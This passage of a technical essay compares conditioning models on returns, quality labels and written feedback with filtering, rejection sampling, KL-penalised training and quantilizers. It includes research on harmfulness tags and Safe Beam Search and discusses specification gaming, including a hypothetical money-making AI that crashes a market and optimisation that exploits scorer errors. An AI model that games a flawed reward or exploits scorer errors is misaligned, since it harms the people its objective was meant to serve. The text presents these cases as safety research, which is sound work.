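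| High | 51.7 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

On the general mixture, the whole gain disappears when the prompt omits the label. Most of the training documents had no label, so a prompt without one conditions the model to produce text like those documents. A developer who labels only part of the corpus therefore has to make sure that users, or the software they use, always supply the label.

The "low" label clearly worsens results on maths, so the model has learned something about quality. But "high" is rarely the best choice, and for code "medium-low" works best. Only about 3.5% of the code collection has the top label, and Cui and colleagues describe this part as templated and narrow in style. Under "high", the model wrote longer programs and more often imported libraries that the test system didn't have. The top label has the least coverage, and its documents can be unusual in ways unrelated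 to solving the task.

A builder should therefore test every label on validation questions rather than assume that the top one is best. Cui and colleagues chose their labels using the benchmarks themselves, which slightly inflates the results. Fixing the label at "high" in advance would still have given an average of 51.7 on the general mixture, well above the 46.8 from ordinary training.

Labels can also introduce unintended habits. With the "high" label, the model trained on the general mixture gave functions long descriptive names, such as calculate_triangular_prism_volume where the MBPP test expected find_Volume. The test calls each function by name, so correct programs failed, and the score fell from 49.6 without a label to 21.8. Cui and colleagues then put the expected name in the prompt. On this version of the test, which the table uses, the model scored 52.1 with no label, 59.4 with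 "high" and 61.5 with "low". The gain on this benchmark seems to come from having any label at all, perhaps because only the maths and code collections had labels, so a label also marks the type of document.

### Keeping bad text under a bad label

Filtering out bad text is the simpler alternative, and amounts to percentile cloning for language models. As with Atari games, it discards examples that the model could still learn something useful from. A rude comment can contain correct grammar and facts, and badly formatted code can contain a good algorithm. In the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

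Filtering also leaves less data, so the model may have to train on the same documents repeatedly. Lu and colleagues tried training only on their best quantile. Toxicity fell further than with all five quantiles, but the text became much less fluent, and the proportion of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Cui and colleagues trained on the top one, two or three quality levels of their maths collection, always with labels. Including the lower levels gave better results for the same amount of computation. The model trained only on the top level began to get worse after about 10²¹ operations, probably because it overfitted to the same few documents.

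A model may also need to see bad text to learn how to handle it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models on harmless maths problems, which can weaken earlier safety training, and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of the requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the second model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The safest text was also smaller in quantity and less varied, which could explain some of the difference.

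The case for keeping everything is weaker when good text is plentiful. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) filtered a web corpus so large that its models never had to repeat a document. Accuracy on a science benchmark generally rose with stricter filtering. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared strict and loose filters and found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. The choice between deleting low-quality text and labeling it depends largely on how much text would survive the filter. Deletion is simple and can work well if enough text remains for the whole training run, but labels are better if the model would have to repeat the remaining text many times.

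### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues train the model to predict a label, instead of having the user supply one when generating. They insert a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful training text, where it makes up 5% of the sequence, and never insert it in safe text. The probability the model gives to this token therefore acts as a running estimate of whether the text is harmful.

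Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version adds a check at each step:

1. Extend each partial text with several likely tokens.
2. For each result, compute the probability that the next token is the harmfulness tag.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
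4. Keep the most probable texts from the other half.

This is a form of search in which the model scores its own output. It takes more compute than plain conditioning because the model has to evaluate every candidate, but it can reject a harmful continuation partway through a text.

It is hard to tell how much the tags contribute. Before adding them, Maini and colleagues had already reduced compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 20.0% by rewriting harmful documents in an educational style and adding examples of refusals and moral explanations. The full system, with tags and the new decoding method, reached 8.4%. They also report about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning, and conclude that tags have to be introduced early. But the model that had tags only in fine-tuning seems to have been pretrained on ordinary data, without the rewritten documents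 and refusals, so those could account for much of the gap.

### Written feedback as the condition

A single score discards most of what a reviewer knows. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two responses that might both score 0.8, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typing errors. Instead of a score, they put the written feedback before the instruction and trained the model to produce the response that had received it. The exact solution has the same formula as for returns, with feedback in place of the return. At generation, the user supplies the feedback they would like to give, such as "accurate and clear".

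Luo and colleagues used a base model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-5-nano write the feedback. On a set of 500 maths problems, the base model answered 63.8% correctly. The trained model had clearly learned to use the condition, answering 68.5% correctly when conditioned on fully positive feedback and 17.1% when conditioned on fully negative feedback. By contrast, a standard instruction-tuned model scored between 76% and 78% whatever feedback the prompt specified.

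The effect is much larger downwards than upwards. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a reviewer praises 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Exact conditioning on praise would raise accuracy to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, and exact conditioning on criticism would lower it to 14%. The trained model came close to this kind of drop but not this kind of rise, because it can easily write a wrong answer on request but still has to solve the problem to write a correct one.

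With a fixed dataset, feedback conditioning averaged 28.8 over five maths benchmarks, slightly below the 30.4 from fine-tuning on correct answers alone and above the base model's 27.0. Luo and colleagues then had the model write new answers conditioned on positive feedback, collected fresh feedback on them, and trained the model on the results. This raised the average to 38.7, about the same as the 38.4 from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which here used numerical scores from the same reviewer.

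The researchers present the method as needing no answer checker or data filtering, but building their training set took both filtering and some way to check answers. They dropped questions that the base model always got right or always got wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. When the requested feedback praised concise answers, each round of training made the answers shorter and the training less stable, so the researchers removed such feedback.

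Cui and colleagues compared critiques with one-word labels in pretraining. On the general mixture, the model trained with critiques averaged 55.7 on the benchmarks, and the model trained with labels averaged 53.1. They conclude that critiques work better, but the test favoured critiques because they picked the best of 50 critiques using the benchmarks and had only five labels to try. Searching the same 50 critiques also raised the ordinary model's score from 46.8 to 49.6, although it had never trained on critiques. Critiques therefore gained 6.1 points over the ordinary model's 49.6, while labels gained 6.3 over its 46.8. Critiques give users a more flexible way to say what they want, but these results do not show that critiques train a better model than labels do.

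A further risk of using critiques is that a model trained to respond to feedback may follow it even when it is wrong, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

### What a "high quality" label selects

Many developers score web text with a classifier trained to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web pages. The score is often called quality, but Nait Saada and colleagues show that it measures something narrower. If p_ref(x) is the probability of document x in the trusted collection and p_web(x) is its probability on the web, an ideal classifier gives the score

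s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose one type of document makes up 10% of both the trusted collection and the web, while another makes up 1% of the collection and 0.01% of the web. The first type scores 0.5 and the second 0.99, although the first is ten times as common in the collection. A high score therefore means that a document's type is much more common in the collection than on the web, but the document may not be typical of the collection.

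Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models on the top-scoring part of a web corpus. As they made the filter stricter, scores on question-answering benchmarks generally improved, but for most trusted collections the models eventually became worse at predicting text from the collection itself. The filter mainly removes bad text, which is useful even if what remains does not resemble the collection.

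Their most surprising result came from filtering twice. They took the top 20% of the web corpus as a new "high-quality" set, large enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and kept the 1% of the corpus it scored highest. A model trained on the new set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. The text that best resembles a reference set is not necessarily the best text to train on, though the reference set here was filtered web text, not a carefully edited collection.

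Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality in a deeper sense. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. When they created dirty text by scrambling the word order of some documents, the cleaner sets mostly passed the test, but sets ranked by the classifier did not. They conclude that the classifier's score has more to do with style and subject matter than with quality.

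A language model that applies written criteria does not depend on a reference collection, but it has its own biases. The judge used by Cui and colleagues gave 3 out of 5 to a correct and well-organised geometry worksheet, partly because the material was elementary. It gave 4 to an algebra explanation that omitted half of the expression to be simplified and ended without a definite answer. One of the sample critiques for the lowest level describes a document as "a code snippet, not a written pre-training document", which criticises its format rather than whether the code works. This may be one reason the "low" label did so well on MBPP. Reading a few dozen documents from each level before training would expose many such problems with little effort.

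## What conditioning on success computes, and how it differs from search

Even with perfect labels and a perfectly trained model, conditioning on success produces a compromise between succeeding more often and staying close to the behaviour policy, so it does not generally produce the best available policy. Russo proved exactly which compromise it is.

### The theorem

Take a task in which every episode ends in success or failure. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of success after action a in state s, with the behaviour policy β making all later choices. Let V(s) be the overall probability of success from that state, which is the average of Q over the behaviour policy's actions. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). The formula from Bayes' rule for the success-conditioned policy π₊ then becomes

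π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s) = β(a | s) × (1 + A(s, a) / V(s)).

Russo relates three quantities:

- The relative advantage is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by V(s). It is the proportional rise in the chance of success if the new policy makes only the present choice and the behaviour policy makes the rest.
- The policy change is the chi-squared divergence, Σ_a (π₊(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s). Dividing by β makes it expensive to favour a rare action.
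- The action-influence, I(s), is the variance of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions, divided by V(s)². It is zero if the behaviour policy always does the same thing, or if all its actions succeed equally often.

These three quantities are equal at every state. By the formula above, π₊/β − 1 equals A/V for every action. The chi-squared divergence is the average square of π₊/β − 1, and the action-influence is the average square of A/V, so the two are equal. The relative advantage is the average of (1 + A/V) × A/V over the behaviour policy's actions. This also equals the average square of A/V, because advantages average to zero under the behaviour policy.

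The theorem itself states that π₊ solves this problem:

maximise Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to Σ_s d₊(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ_s d₊(s) I(s).

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the behaviour policy, d₊(s) is the expected number in its successful episodes, and χ²(s) is the policy change at s. The sum to maximise is called the first-order improvement because it ignores how a new policy changes which states are visited. The proof rewrites this sum as an average of the product of π/β − 1 and A/V. When the average square of π/β − 1 is capped, this average is largest if π/β − 1 is proportional to A/V, and conditioning makes the two equal.

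Trust-region methods improve a policy within a limit on how far it can move, and PPO is a popular relative of them. Developers have to set that limit by hand, whereas here the data determine it. Russo also shows that the true chance of success, which accounts for the changed states, rises at every state by at least the proportion I(s). Exact conditioning on success therefore never makes a policy worse, provided that the labels define success as what the developer wants.

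### The running example again

The theorem applies to episodes that either succeed or fail, but returns in the running example range from 0 to 10. Russo therefore labels each episode a success with probability proportional to its return. Here that probability is the return divided by 10, so an episode with a return of 6 is labeled a success 60% of the time. The success rate is then a tenth of the average return, so raising one raises the other.

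| Action | Old probability | Chance of success | Factor Q/V | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Gamble | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Skilled | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The average return rises from 5.0 to 0.72 × 6 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.16 × 8 = 5.84. The three quantities are

- relative advantage: (5.84 − 5.0) / 5.0 = 0.168
- policy change: 0.12²/0.6 + 0.18²/0.3 + 0.06²/0.1 = 0.168
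- action-influence: (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.3²) / 0.5² = 0.168.

Steady gains more probability than Skilled, although Skilled is better, because Steady was already common. If a developer used the same chi-squared limit to promote only Skilled, taking probability from the other two actions in proportion to their probabilities, Skilled would reach about 22%, and the average return would be only 5.41.

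Conditioning on a return of exactly 8 did far better, with an average return of 8. It also changed the policy much more. Putting all the probability on one action gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/β(a) − 1, which is 9 for Skilled, more than fifty times the change above. A stricter definition of success can separate good actions from bad ones more sharply, but it no longer guarantees an improvement and can favor actions with volatile returns.

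### Why the gain can be tiny

Russo gives an example with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy plays each half the time and wins 50% of its games. After conditioning on a win, the policy plays the better machine 50.5% of the time and wins 50.005% of its games. Always playing the better machine would win 50.5%, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001. Value learning with enough data would find the better machine and always play it.

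Conditioning is also poor at making rare actions likely. Q cannot exceed 1, so an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V. Quantilizers have a similar bound. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, no action's probability can more than double. The chi-squared limit restricts rare actions much more than a limit on the KL divergence, which most trust-region methods use. For an action that the behaviour policy takes once in a million tries, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows a probability of about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 allows about 9.5%.

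One remedy is to condition on success repeatedly. Brun and Sun prove that this converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes.

The identity suggests a test for developers that needs no new trials or labels. They can run the old and new policies on the states from held-out successful episodes and compute the chi-squared divergence between the policies' action probabilities. If the divergence is small, the policy has hardly improved, but a large divergence doesn't guarantee improvement, because a badly trained network can change a lot without getting better. Russo leaves open how well the test works for large models.

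Conditioning is also related to policy gradient methods. Russo shows that the first training step towards π₊ points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. A developer who collected fresh data after every step would be running REINFORCE. With a fixed dataset, training instead converges to π₊.

### Sampling until an output passes

Conditioning helps little on the slot machines because luck decides almost every game. Scored text is the opposite case, since a given answer either passes a fixed test or fails it. If we treat the whole answer as a single action and let ρ be the model's pass rate on a prompt, then Q is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, and the action-influence is (1 − ρ)/ρ. For a model that passes 5% of the time, this is 19, so exact conditioning multiplies the pass rate by 20, raising it to 100%.

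Rejection sampling, a simple form of search, gives the same result as conditioning on success. A program generates an answer, scores it, and starts again if the answer fails. If each attempt passes with probability ρ, the chance of returning a particular passing answer y is P(y) on the first attempt, (1 − ρ)P(y) on the second, (1 − ρ)²P(y) on the third, and so on. These add up to P(y)/ρ, which is the probability of y given that it passes, by Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes rejection sampling as the simplest way to imitate a conditioned model by changing only how the original model generates text.

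The match survives when the model conditions one token at a time. Adding a token fully determines the next state, so Q for that token is just V for the state that follows. The probability of the whole answer is

P(y) × V(s₂)/V(s₁) × V(s₃)/V(s₂) × … × 1/V(s_n) = P(y)/V(s₁),

where V(s₁) is ρ and the final 1 means that the finished answer passes. Everything else cancels. The cancellation fails when the environment adds luck of its own. Someone who could replay the running example until it returned 10 would always get 10, while a policy conditioned on 10 picks Gamble and averages 2.

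Keeping the best of a fixed number of candidates differs from conditioning on success because the best candidate may still fail. With ten candidates and a pass rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is only about 40%. When scores are graded, each extra candidate also tends to raise the best score. Conditioning on "above the threshold" does not favor higher scores among the candidates that pass, however long the model runs.

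A real model only approximates the conditional distribution. For text, Russo shows that if the loss on successful texts exceeds the minimum possible by Δ, the model's success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the exact distribution's. An excess of 0.02 would guarantee a success rate of at least 90%. But this excess is for the whole text, so a 1,000-token answer is allowed an average of only 0.00002 per token. This may be one reason positive feedback raised accuracy so little in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

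### Cost, checking and errors

Conditioning and search have the same ideal outputs, so the case for conditioning rests on practical differences. At a pass rate of 5%, rejection sampling has to generate and score 20 attempts on average for each answer, while a conditioned model generates one. But conditioning requires labels and training in advance. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generation, so fine-tuning on 100 million labelled tokens would take as much computation as the 19 extra attempts for each of about 16,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, excluding scoring. A developer who needs a few hundred answers should probably search, and one who serves millions of users has more reason to condition. Conditioning also works where retries are impossible, such as for a robot that cannot undo a fall and has no simulator in which to try an action first.

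One can also search with a sequence model trained on trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the decision transformer with the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts future states and rewards as well as actions. The Trajectory Transformer uses beam search to compare several predicted futures before acting. This search needs no trials in the environment, but the plan can only be as good as the model's predictions.

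Search scores each candidate output, so if every candidate fails, the program can report failure or give no answer. A conditioned model returns an output whether or not it meets the condition, and the label "high quality" in the prompt is not evidence that the output is high quality. The two methods work well together. If conditioning raises the pass rate from 5% to 50%, finding an output that passes a checker takes two attempts on average instead of 20.

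The scorer's errors affect both search and conditioning. Suppose the scorer accepts the 4% of a model's answers that are correct and another 1% that are wrong, and rejects the rest. Rejection sampling and exact conditioning on acceptance then both return a wrong answer 20% of the time. Search scores new candidates, and when it keeps only the highest-scoring one, comparing more candidates makes it more likely to pick one the scorer overrates. Conditioning uses the scorer only on the training data, so the model learns the scorer's errors on that data and adds some of its own.

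Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer works without the penalties that value learning needs because it does not optimise against a learned function, whose errors it could exploit. This argument is plausible for moderate target returns. It is weaker when the user picks an extreme target, or tries many targets and keeps the one with the best measured score, because either choice reintroduces optimisation.

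### Exponential weighting and KL penalties

Developers often train language models to maximise reward directly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write P(x) for the original model's probability of text x and r(x) for its reward. The new model π maximises

E_π[r(x)] − λ KL(π ‖ P),

where E_π is the average over texts from π, and KL(π ‖ P) is the average of log π(x) − log P(x) over the same texts.

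Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is

π*(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = λ(log π*(x) − log P(x) + log Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels log P(x) and leaves

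λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is constant. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

In the running example, with each action's average return as its reward, the optimum depends heavily on λ:

| Policy | Steady | Gamble | Skilled | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
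| Success conditioning | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 5.84 |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 6.42 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.55 | 7.08 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | under 0.001 | 0.90 | 7.80 |

As λ shrinks, the policy approaches pure reward maximisation, while success conditioning has no such setting. The two policies coincide when r is the logarithm of the probability of success and λ is 1, because exp(r/λ) is then the probability of success and the formula for π* becomes Bayes' rule. In a one-step problem, the success-conditioned policy therefore maximises the probability of success within a chi-squared limit, and also maximises the logarithm of that probability minus a KL penalty.

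If the output determines the return, a return-conditioned model can also sample from π*, the same distribution that KL-penalised training targets. The program does this by drawing its target returns according to the exponential rule that Kumar and colleagues derived, which works for any λ without further training.

Supervised training minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, which heavily penalises leaving out anything the target contains. KL-penalised training minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises producing text that the target rarely contains. When a model is too small to match the target, supervised training tends to spread probability too widely, while KL-penalised training tends to miss some of the target's variety.

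The result about the optimum also gives little information about a training run that stops before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that KL-penalised training can be viewed as an approximate Bayesian update, but points out that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping early. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model, but not the reward that the proxy was meant to measure.

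Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it, which helps diagnose failures. Suppose a conditioned model writes poor text. The developer can use the same scorer to draw rejection samples from the unconditioned model. If those samples are also poor, the problem is in the labels; if they are good, the conditioned model has failed to learn what the labels contain.

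### Where the choice is made

If a conditioned model does not compare alternatives when it runs, something else must make it favor good outputs over bad ones. That is arguably the labels, the requested condition, or the learned weights.

The argument for crediting the labels is that they contain all the information about which outcomes are good. In the Key-to-Door task, cloning the successful episodes worked as well as the decision transformer, so selecting those episodes accounted for most of the performance. Search can also produce the labels. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the values of the possible moves. It then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these values, so the search took place before training. The networks played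 at grandmaster level against humans with no search at run time, but did not fully match engines that search.

The same labels and weights can produce good or bad behaviour, depending on the requested condition. An agent trained on LunarLander, for example, landed well or badly on request. An even clearer example comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on random walks through a graph. Each step gave a reward of −1 until the walk reached a goal, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps remaining. At each node, their program chose a return, favouring the highest ones that the model predicted were possible, and the model then produced an action to match. This method found shortest paths, although the training data contained no expert demonstrations. The preference for short paths came entirely from the rule for choosing returns. That rule optimises over one number,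 which is much easier than searching over paths.

Neither the labels nor the condition specifies what to do in a state that isn't in the data, so the network has to use what is stored in its weights to work out which action would lead to the requested return. In familiar states, it may be enough to recall what successful episodes did. In new states, the network may rely on similarities to familiar ones, or it may have learned to work through the consequences of its actions.

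### Planning inside the network

A network could do a kind of search internally, even when no program around it does. The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose neural network can choose moves by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network's choice depends unusually strongly on its internal data about the square where a piece will land two turns later. It also reports that some of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, carry information from future moves back to the present one, and that a probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal state, predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves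 ahead and processes several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

Leela's network can look ahead in a single pass, but it learned to do so from search. Its training data come from games in which Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves, and the network learned to predict how often the search visited each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). A better example of lookahead learned without search is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no search. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers found that the agent's internal states encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

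Internal look-ahead is less dependable than explicit search, which chooses a move from the result of looking ahead. In Leela's network, tendencies learned from ordinary games can override that result. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output layer to its intermediate layers to find the network's top move at each stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted the output toward safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Tree search would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move.

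Language models give weaker evidence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, although earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and built the line towards it.

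*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easy it is to mistake stored information for a plan. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models got the rhyme from the first line's last word when they produced it, and did not use the information stored at the line break.

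None of these networks takes a requested return or quality label as input. Networks that do may plan to some extent, because a high return often depends on consequences many steps away, and a network that could work these out would predict the recorded actions better. If the data come from people or programs that plan, imitating them well may also require planning. But simple cues are often enough for good predictions. In the walking tasks, a small network without memory did almost as well as the decision transformer. Planning therefore seems more likely in large models on tasks like chess or programming than in small models that control a walking robot. Ma and Rui's method could test directly whether a return-conditioned network plans. A researcher would look for a representation of later actions in the network, replace it with one from a run with a different target, and see whether the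 next action changes.

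## Conditioning on the top percentiles compared with quantilization

Conditioning on success multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V, where V is the behaviour policy's chance of success. Several years before the decision transformer, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a safety design based on a similar limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal and gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, the system has no reason to avoid a plan that crashes the market. A quantilizer limits how far the system can depart from ordinary behaviour, so that mistakes in the utility function do limited damage.

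### Taylor's quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer has a base distribution γ over actions, a utility function and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. The base distribution might give each action the probability that a human would take it. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best action that the base distribution contains.

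The quantilizer picks action a with probability π_q(a), which is γ(a)/q for actions above the cut-off and 0 for actions below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. In the running example, with the behaviour policy as the base, the average return as the utility and q = 0.16, Skilled ranks first and fills 10 of the 16 percentage points, and Steady fills the other 6. The quantilizer therefore picks Skilled 62.5% of the time and Steady 37.5%, for an average return of 7.25.

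Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's:

Σ_a π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_a γ(a) c(a).

The result follows if π_q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, because we can then multiply both sides by c(a) and sum over actions. For actions above and below the cut-off, this inequality follows from the definition. For the action on the cut-off, let B be the total base probability of the actions above it. Those actions have total probability B/q under the quantilizer, which leaves (q − B)/q for the cut-off action. Since B plus the cut-off action's base probability is at least q, that base probability is at least q − B, so (q − B)/q is at most γ(a)/q.

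A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds even if the cost is unknown. The bound is also tight. If Skilled has a hidden cost of 1 in the running example and the other actions have none, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.625, which is exactly 1/0.16 times as much.

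No policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. The bound must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so a policy cannot choose any action a with probability above γ(a)/q. Under these caps, a policy maximizes expected utility if it gives the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what the quantilizer does.

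The assumption that costs are never negative matters more than it may seem. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the bound to actions with hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose that no action's hidden benefit exceeds b, and that the hidden effects under the base distribution average no worse than −k. Measuring each action's shortfall from b gives a cost that is never negative and averages at most b + k, so Taylor's bound applies to it. The quantilizer's hidden effects therefore average at least

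b − (b + k)/q.

With k = 1, b = 0 and q = 0.1, the average hidden loss is at most 10. With b = 5, it could reach 55, because the base distribution may contain large harms that large benefits cancel out, and the quantilizer may pick the harms without the benefits. If hidden benefits have no limit, Carey shows that there is no guarantee, and plain imitation is the only safe choice in the worst case.

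### Three ways to ask for high reward

It isn't obvious how to build a quantilizer, since nobody can write down the probability of every ordinary action. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a generative model on human behaviour and using the model as the base distribution. A reply to the post argues that reward labels make the rest trivial, because a developer can simply condition on a reward in the top 5% of those observed so far. The reply counts this as one of three ways to get high reward from a generative model:

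- With a fixed target, the user requests one particular return, such as 100. This resembles satisficing, which means settling for a result that is good enough.
- With a percentile condition, the user requests a return in the top 5%, or some other fraction, of the returns in the data. The reply calls this the quantilizer approach.
- With exponential weighting, the program favours high target returns by the exponential rule of Kumar and colleagues. The reply calls this the optimizer approach.

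Under exponential weighting, a high enough reward can outweigh almost any rarity. Suppose one text in a million has a reward 20 points above all the others, which are equal. With λ = 1, exponential weighting multiplies its probability relative to the others by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the program produces this text 99.8% of the time. That is excellent if the text is a masterpiece, but its high reward may also be a scoring error. Conditioning on the top 5% would raise the text's probability to at most 20 in a million.

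Other writers are less sure that anyone knows how to build a quantilizer. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of training AI systems to be averse to risk calls training quantilizers an open problem. If conditioning on a percentile produced a quantilizer, that problem would be solved for any task with labelled data.

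### A percentile covers a range of returns

A decision transformer takes a single number as its target. A developer who requests the 95th-percentile return to get the top 5% of episodes is therefore selecting a much narrower set. If the 95th-percentile return is 90, the top 5% includes episodes that scored 91, 95 and 100, while a target of 90 selects only the episodes at the lower edge of that group.

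The narrower event also has a weaker guarantee. Conditioning on an event with probability p multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/p. This limit is 20 for the top 5%, but it is 500 for a target of exactly 90 if only 0.2% of episodes had that return. When returns are finely graded, the probability of any exact value is close to zero, so the limit is too high to rule out much. A trained network will probably blend episodes with similar returns, which makes the event wider in practice, but the developer doesn't know how wide.

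In the running example, the top 16% of the log consists of the episodes that returned 8 or 10. A target of exactly 8, the lower of these returns, selects only Skilled and earns an average of 8. Conditioning on the full top 16% earns much less, as the next calculation shows. The exact target does better here only because no unreliable action happens to return 8.

There are two simple ways to get the intended condition, a return in the top 5%. The developer can label each episode by whether it met this condition and train on that label. Or, before each episode, the program can draw a target return at random from the top 5% of returns in the data. In a one-step task, averaging over these targets gives the same action probabilities as conditioning on the top 5% directly.

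The developer also has to decide which episodes to rank against each other. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and that 9.9% of the answers to easy prompts are in the overall top 5%, but only 0.1% of the answers to hard ones. On a hard prompt, conditioning on the overall top 5% can make an answer 1,000 times as likely. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately limits this increase to a factor of 20, but requires either many answers per prompt or a model that predicts how scores vary between prompts.

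### Ranking actions and ranking outcomes

Even with the right fraction, the two methods can rank different things. Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, which averages over luck, while conditioning on the top percentiles ranks episodes by their actual returns, which are partly due to luck.

The running example shows the difference. The top 16% of the log consists of the 10% of episodes in which Skilled returned 8 and the 6% in which Gamble returned 10. Conditioning on this group gives

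- P(Skilled | top 16%) = 0.10 / 0.16 = 62.5%
- P(Gamble | top 16%) = 0.06 / 0.16 = 37.5%.

Conditioning gives an average return of 0.625 × 8 + 0.375 × 2 = 5.75, compared with 7.25 for the quantilizer. Both choose Skilled 62.5% of the time, but otherwise the quantilizer chooses Steady, which averages 6, while conditioning chooses Gamble, which averages 2. A stricter condition would lower the average return further, because the top 6% of the log contains only Gamble.

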